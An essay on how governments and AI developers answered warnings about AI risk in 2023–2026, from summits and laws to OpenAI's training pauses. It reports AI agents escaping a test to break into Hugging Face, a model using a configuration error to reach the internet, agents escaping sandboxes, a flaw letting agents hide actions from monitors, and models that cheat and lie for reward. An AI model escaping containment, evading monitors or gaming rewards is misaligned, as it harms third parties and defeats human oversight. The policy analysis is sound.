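Between 2023 and 2026, the people building advanced AI repeatedly told presidents, ministers and legislators that it might become dangerous. Leaders heard these warnings, so a lack of warning was not the main problem. Whether their response counts as policy inaction depends on whether the warnings were correct, and nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But the narrower warning that AI agents could escape a test and attack other people's computers came true in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

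### The first warnings, 2023–2025

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to a US Senate subcommittee that July.

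Governments responded to the warnings within months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report some of their test results. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain also founded what is now its AI Security Institute that month. The EU added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act, which became law in 2024.

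The American response did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the next month Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much restriction would paralyse a promising technology. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave private companies the central role. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published that November by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepted the administration's dislike of heavy regulation but warned against waiting for proof, because precautions take time to build and a government that starts only when a threat has fully appeared will be late.

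### The appeals of 2026

Amodei made the most detailed appeals. In January he published a 38-page essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of an imminent danger of civilisation-level damage unless governments and companies acted quickly and well. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

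By September 2026, Amodei had decided that better precautions would not be enough and that companies also had to slow down. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." A staff letter in July had used nearly the same title. He had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could speed up progress further, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone far beyond their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

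The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Dario Amodei's plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

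Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him within days. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's systems, briefed the US Congress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved on to principles for legislation.

The bleakest of these warnings came that month from Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In 2013 he had expected developers to get practice on easier control problems before they faced the hardest ones. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) now argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost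 the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He says a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

All of these were strategic warnings, and leaders could not easily check them. Frisch and Peierls had given British officials a calculation that any physicist could repeat, but much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is inside the companies that report it. Amodei's forecast about hijacked computers is more useful because it has a date. If nothing like it is possible by September 2027, he was wrong at least about the timing.

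### Washington's answer

Trump refused to slow AI down. He said "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he also argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement could deal with anyone who misused the technology. He repeatedly called the warnings a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

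The argument about law enforcement covers only part of the danger. Police can arrest a criminal who uses AI to rob a bank, but no criminal directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Prosecutors might charge a careless developer, but only after the damage is done. The Justice Department task force announced on 5 November mainly targets misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a note by the law firm Bracewell, adds that the task force will advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

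Trump obtained a promise from AI companies rather than a law. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord, agreeing to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord had no public timetable until 3 December, when US officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. These dates at least let outsiders ask in the new year whether a company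 has an auditor. But each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

The government's other main step was the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". He announced it on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer with no background in the technology industry, as its head. The force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*), so the report should arrive by about mid-February 2027. The force is also reviewing how companies report incidents and what officials could do under existing powers, and it is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled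 threats" (Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*).

Clayton now both oversees American intelligence and coordinates AI policy, which could help the government respond to warnings faster. But his first task is to keep the United States in the lead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. That task will make it harder for him to recommend a pause, even if his own analysts give him grounds for one.

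Trump's tone had changed somewhat by November. On the 19th, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he said that AI was almost entirely good but needed great care, and that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day he announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would set "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and says he gave no details. He was under pressure at home from a series of technology outages, after which he replaced the White House cyber director. Voters of both parties had also just shown that they opposed unlimited building of data centres. These events may have influenced him more than the experts did, but the timing alone does not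 prove it.

### Talking to China

Trump and Xi had agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue. The channel could be valuable even if neither country slows down. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if runaway agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. The affected country might mistake an accident for an attack, and neither government has an obvious way to reassure the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, says the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

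On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods of testing models before release and to report serious incidents to each other directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the reporting channel was working. After the Shenzhen meeting he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained what counts as "major", how much involvement is enough or how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

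China, like Trump, did not favor Amodei's proposed slowdown, and Alberto reports that it dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given it some reason to object, because he wanted to combine slower development with tighter limits on chips for China, so that Beijing could not overtake the democracies in the meantime. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to stay behind. Washington tightened the chip limits again on 16 November, two days before the summit began. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to talk.

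### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, and it can fine American companies without Washington's consent.

Britain has good information but no comparable law. Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill to create them, and a week later a parliamentary committee called for one. The AI Security Institute's experts brief the prime minister directly, so a shortage of expert advice can't explain the absence of a law. A British law would have less leverage than an American or European one, because most frontier developers are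 in the United States and Britain is a smaller market, but Labour knew this when it made its promise.

### What the developers did

Developers, who are also decision-makers, received the same warnings, often from their own staff, and could act on them without a vote in Congress.

A looser version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, 29 days after Amodei's January essay appeared. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones pass it. The old pledge would also have given false comfort if Anthropic had never intended to keep it in those conditions. But two companies of roughly equal ability could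 now each decline to pause because of the other.

OpenAI paused some training twice. After learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI's 18 August announcement that its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

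OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 20 September, despite the summer's repairs, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

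The public learned this only on 23 October, when training had been running for three weeks. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI therefore decided alone when it was safe to continue, which is the decision Amodei wanted outside evaluators to check.

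OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Giving up a finished product is expensive, so this is better evidence of concern than an essay. The decision protected customers and the people they might have harmed, but it did not necessarily limit how OpenAI used the model internally. Musk similarly told Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If all companies did that, governments would know even less about the best models than they do now.

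OpenAI's two pauses together came to about 25 days, and the first was only partial. Amodei had asked for a year or two.

### Binding, voluntary or nothing

The table measures the time to each response from a warning that the decision-maker had certainly received. For governments in 2023, that warning is the extinction statement of 30 May, and in 2026 it is OpenAI's public admission of 21 July or Amodei's essay.

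| Decision-maker | Warning | Response | Interval | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States under Biden | May 2023 | Order to report test results, October 2023 | 5 months | Binding, revoked in January 2025 |
| California | May 2023 | Law on safety frameworks and incidents, September 2025 | 28 months | Binding |
| European Union | May 2023 | Power to enforce rules for the most capable models, August 2026 | 38 months | Binding |
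| Britain | May 2023 | No frontier AI law by September 2026 | Over 39 months | None, apart from voluntary testing |
| United States under Trump | 21 July 2026 | White House accord, 29 September | 70 days | Voluntary |
| United States and China | 21 July 2026 | Agreement on an incident channel, 25 September | 66 days | Voluntary |
| United States under Trump | 12 September 2026 | Refusal to slow development | – | None |
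| OpenAI | 20 July 2026, its own discovery | Two-week partial pause | About 15 days at most | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | 20 September 2026 | 11-day pause | Same day | Voluntary |

The lasting binding measures took more than two years, while every response to the events of 2026 was voluntary and came within weeks. Developers responded fastest because the employees who saw the evidence worked for the people who could stop the training. Speed alone does not close the warning-response gap, and an accord whose first deadline is 31 December cannot yet count as an adequate response. Legislators also reacted to this warning less slowly than the long intervals suggest, because the EU had proposed the AI Act in 2021 for other reasons and later widened it.

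### Why leaders did not do more

Disagreement among experts can explain only some of the inaction. A president who hears one specialist predict a takeover and another dismiss it might well wait, but the EU and California legislated despite the same disagreement. Nor can disagreement explain why leaders refused measures that both sides could accept. Even sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient, and compulsory incident reports would help with that whoever is right about superintelligence.

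Rivalry with China has more evidence behind it, because Trump and Clayton cite it themselves. It also fits what the developers did, since Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead. But American officials describe their lead as large. Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the United States could pause for some months without losing its lead. Officials may privately be less sure, particularly after DeepSeek, or they may fear that a pause would be hard to end. In either case, rivalry is a reason not to slow down, but a poor reason not to require audits and incident reports, which would barely slow anyone.

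Cost also discourages developers from pausing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the company's August precautions had caused great cost and delay to its research. A developer that pauses bears the cost and delay immediately, while everyone shares any benefit, which may never be visible because people don't notice accidents that were prevented. This helps to explain why OpenAI kept its pauses short. It explains less about how governments acted, because they would not have paid for the pauses.

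The commercial interests of people warning about AI have made their warnings easier to dismiss. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public before Amodei published his September essay. Some readers took the essay for marketing, though it is not obvious that telling investors a product may become uncontrollable helps to sell it. Regulation might also protect large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and announced his own AI company less than four months later. Leaders were right to be suspicious of claims that only the claimant could check. That reason for suspicion does not apply to the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, which outsiders confirmed and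 which embarrassed the company responsible.

Governments also lack staff. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that the US government has some capable teams, but they are often small and overextended, and most of the relevant experts work elsewhere. Hiring an outsider usually takes months. The shortage weakens decisions that depend on technical judgement, such as whether a repaired system is safe. But more experts would not by themselves have produced a law on frontier AI, since Britain has one of the best-staffed testing institutes in the world and still has no such law.

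None of these explanations accounts well for why Washington preferred promises even to rules that would cost little. The simplest explanation is that Trump believes what he has said, that regulation would stifle innovation and that the warnings were a hoax. A leader who believes this has no reason to weigh the details. His refusal also prevented the companies from taking some steps on their own. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the force could, without a new statute, tell companies what they may agree on.

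### The case for restraint

Trump's refusal to slow AI down may still have been right. The argument for slowing down rests largely on the claim that progress is speeding up as AI takes over AI research. The writer Ramez Naam disputed this in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat, when they ought to be climbing if AI were rapidly taking over research. The same month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, denied that GPT-6 Astra amounted to AGI, despite its high test scores. If they are right, there is more time than Amodei and Christiano think, and rules written in a hurry could lock in the wrong precautions for years.

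Delaying AI could also do harm. Amodei himself expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a one-year slowdown, though nobody could name them in advance. The incidents of 2026 caused alarm but no known injuries.

Naam's evidence is about how fast AI will progress, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face already existed. The evidence is also one reading of one company's tests. It is a much better argument against slowing the whole industry than against checking what today's models do.

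Comparing probable losses with costs gives very different thresholds for these two decisions. The low end of Amodei's forecast of damage by hijacked computers is $200 billion. If slowing the industry would cost $80 billion and avert half the damage, it is worthwhile only if the probability of the damage is above 80 / (0.5 × 200), or 80 per cent. If compulsory reporting and independent audits would cost $1 billion and avert a tenth of the damage, they are worthwhile above 1 / (0.1 × 200), or 5 per cent. The costs and the shares averted are invented, but large changes in them would still leave a gap between the thresholds. If the real danger is the takeover Christiano describes, the loss in the formula should be much larger. At $20 trillion, the threshold for the slowdown falls to 0.8 per cent, and the main question is whether such a loss is plausible at all.

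### Preparing to act

A government that declines to act now can still prepare to act quickly later. CNAS proposes three capacities for this. The first is situational awareness, which means knowing what the models can do. CNAS would build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency where Christiano worked. The second is policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly when the evidence changes. The third is incident response, which means containing damage and learning from it afterwards.

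The CNAS paper's more useful ideas are for officials to write plans for particular dangers before they arise, and to prepare a scheme of compulsory testing and information-sharing in case the voluntary one fails. The compulsory scheme answers the complaint that early rules are guesswork, because nobody has to obey it until it is needed. CNAS published the paper eight months before the Hugging Face attack. The Super Intelligence Force resembles the group of agencies CNAS wanted, though under different leadership, and Clayton's duties include response plans. No compulsory fallback scheme has appeared in public.

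The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and non-profits who already have security clearance and whom the government could call up in a crisis. Agencies would also sign contracts in advance and pay little until they needed the work. The time saved could matter a great deal in an emergency. Nobody has tried such a corps for AI, and it would face a conflict of interest, since many of the best-qualified reservists would work for the developer whose model had caused the crisis, or for a competitor. The Super Intelligence Force's leaders include the director of the federal personnel office, so the force could at least speed up hiring.

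A standing warning council would address leaders' disbelief in warnings rather than a lack of expertise. A small group with access to the president would hear serious warnings, including those from company employees, and present each one to him with a deadline for a reply. He could reject any of them but would have to give his reasons each time. The history of the atomic bomb offers evidence for and against such a council. Roosevelt's small policy group of October 1941 let Vannevar Bush bring decisions directly to him, while Lyman Briggs's uranium committee had received warnings for two years with little result. A council would therefore need members able to judge the evidence and a duty to pass it on.

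Crisis exercises have a longer record. In 2016 Exercise Cygnus showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, but the government had not carried out many of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. An American exercise in 2019, Crimson Contagion, exposed confusion over which agency was in charge, and much the same confusion followed in 2020. OpenAI's escape tests in September 2026 had a better result because the company would not restart training until it had repaired the weaknesses the agents found. Government exercises might do more good if some decision, such as the release of money, had to wait for the repairs.

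The remaining proposal is to agree on thresholds in advance, so that when a model reaches a certain level of ability, a response follows without a new debate. OpenAI's framework shows that this can work up to a point. The company announced that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, tightened its controls, and later limited access to the model's full abilities. But it also started to rewrite the framework while the model was at the threshold, and Anthropic had removed its own pledge to pause in February. A company that writes its own threshold can move it when it becomes hard to keep. The published milestones of the White House accord do not address this problem, because they specify when a company must have an auditor but not what a model would have to do before the company must stop.
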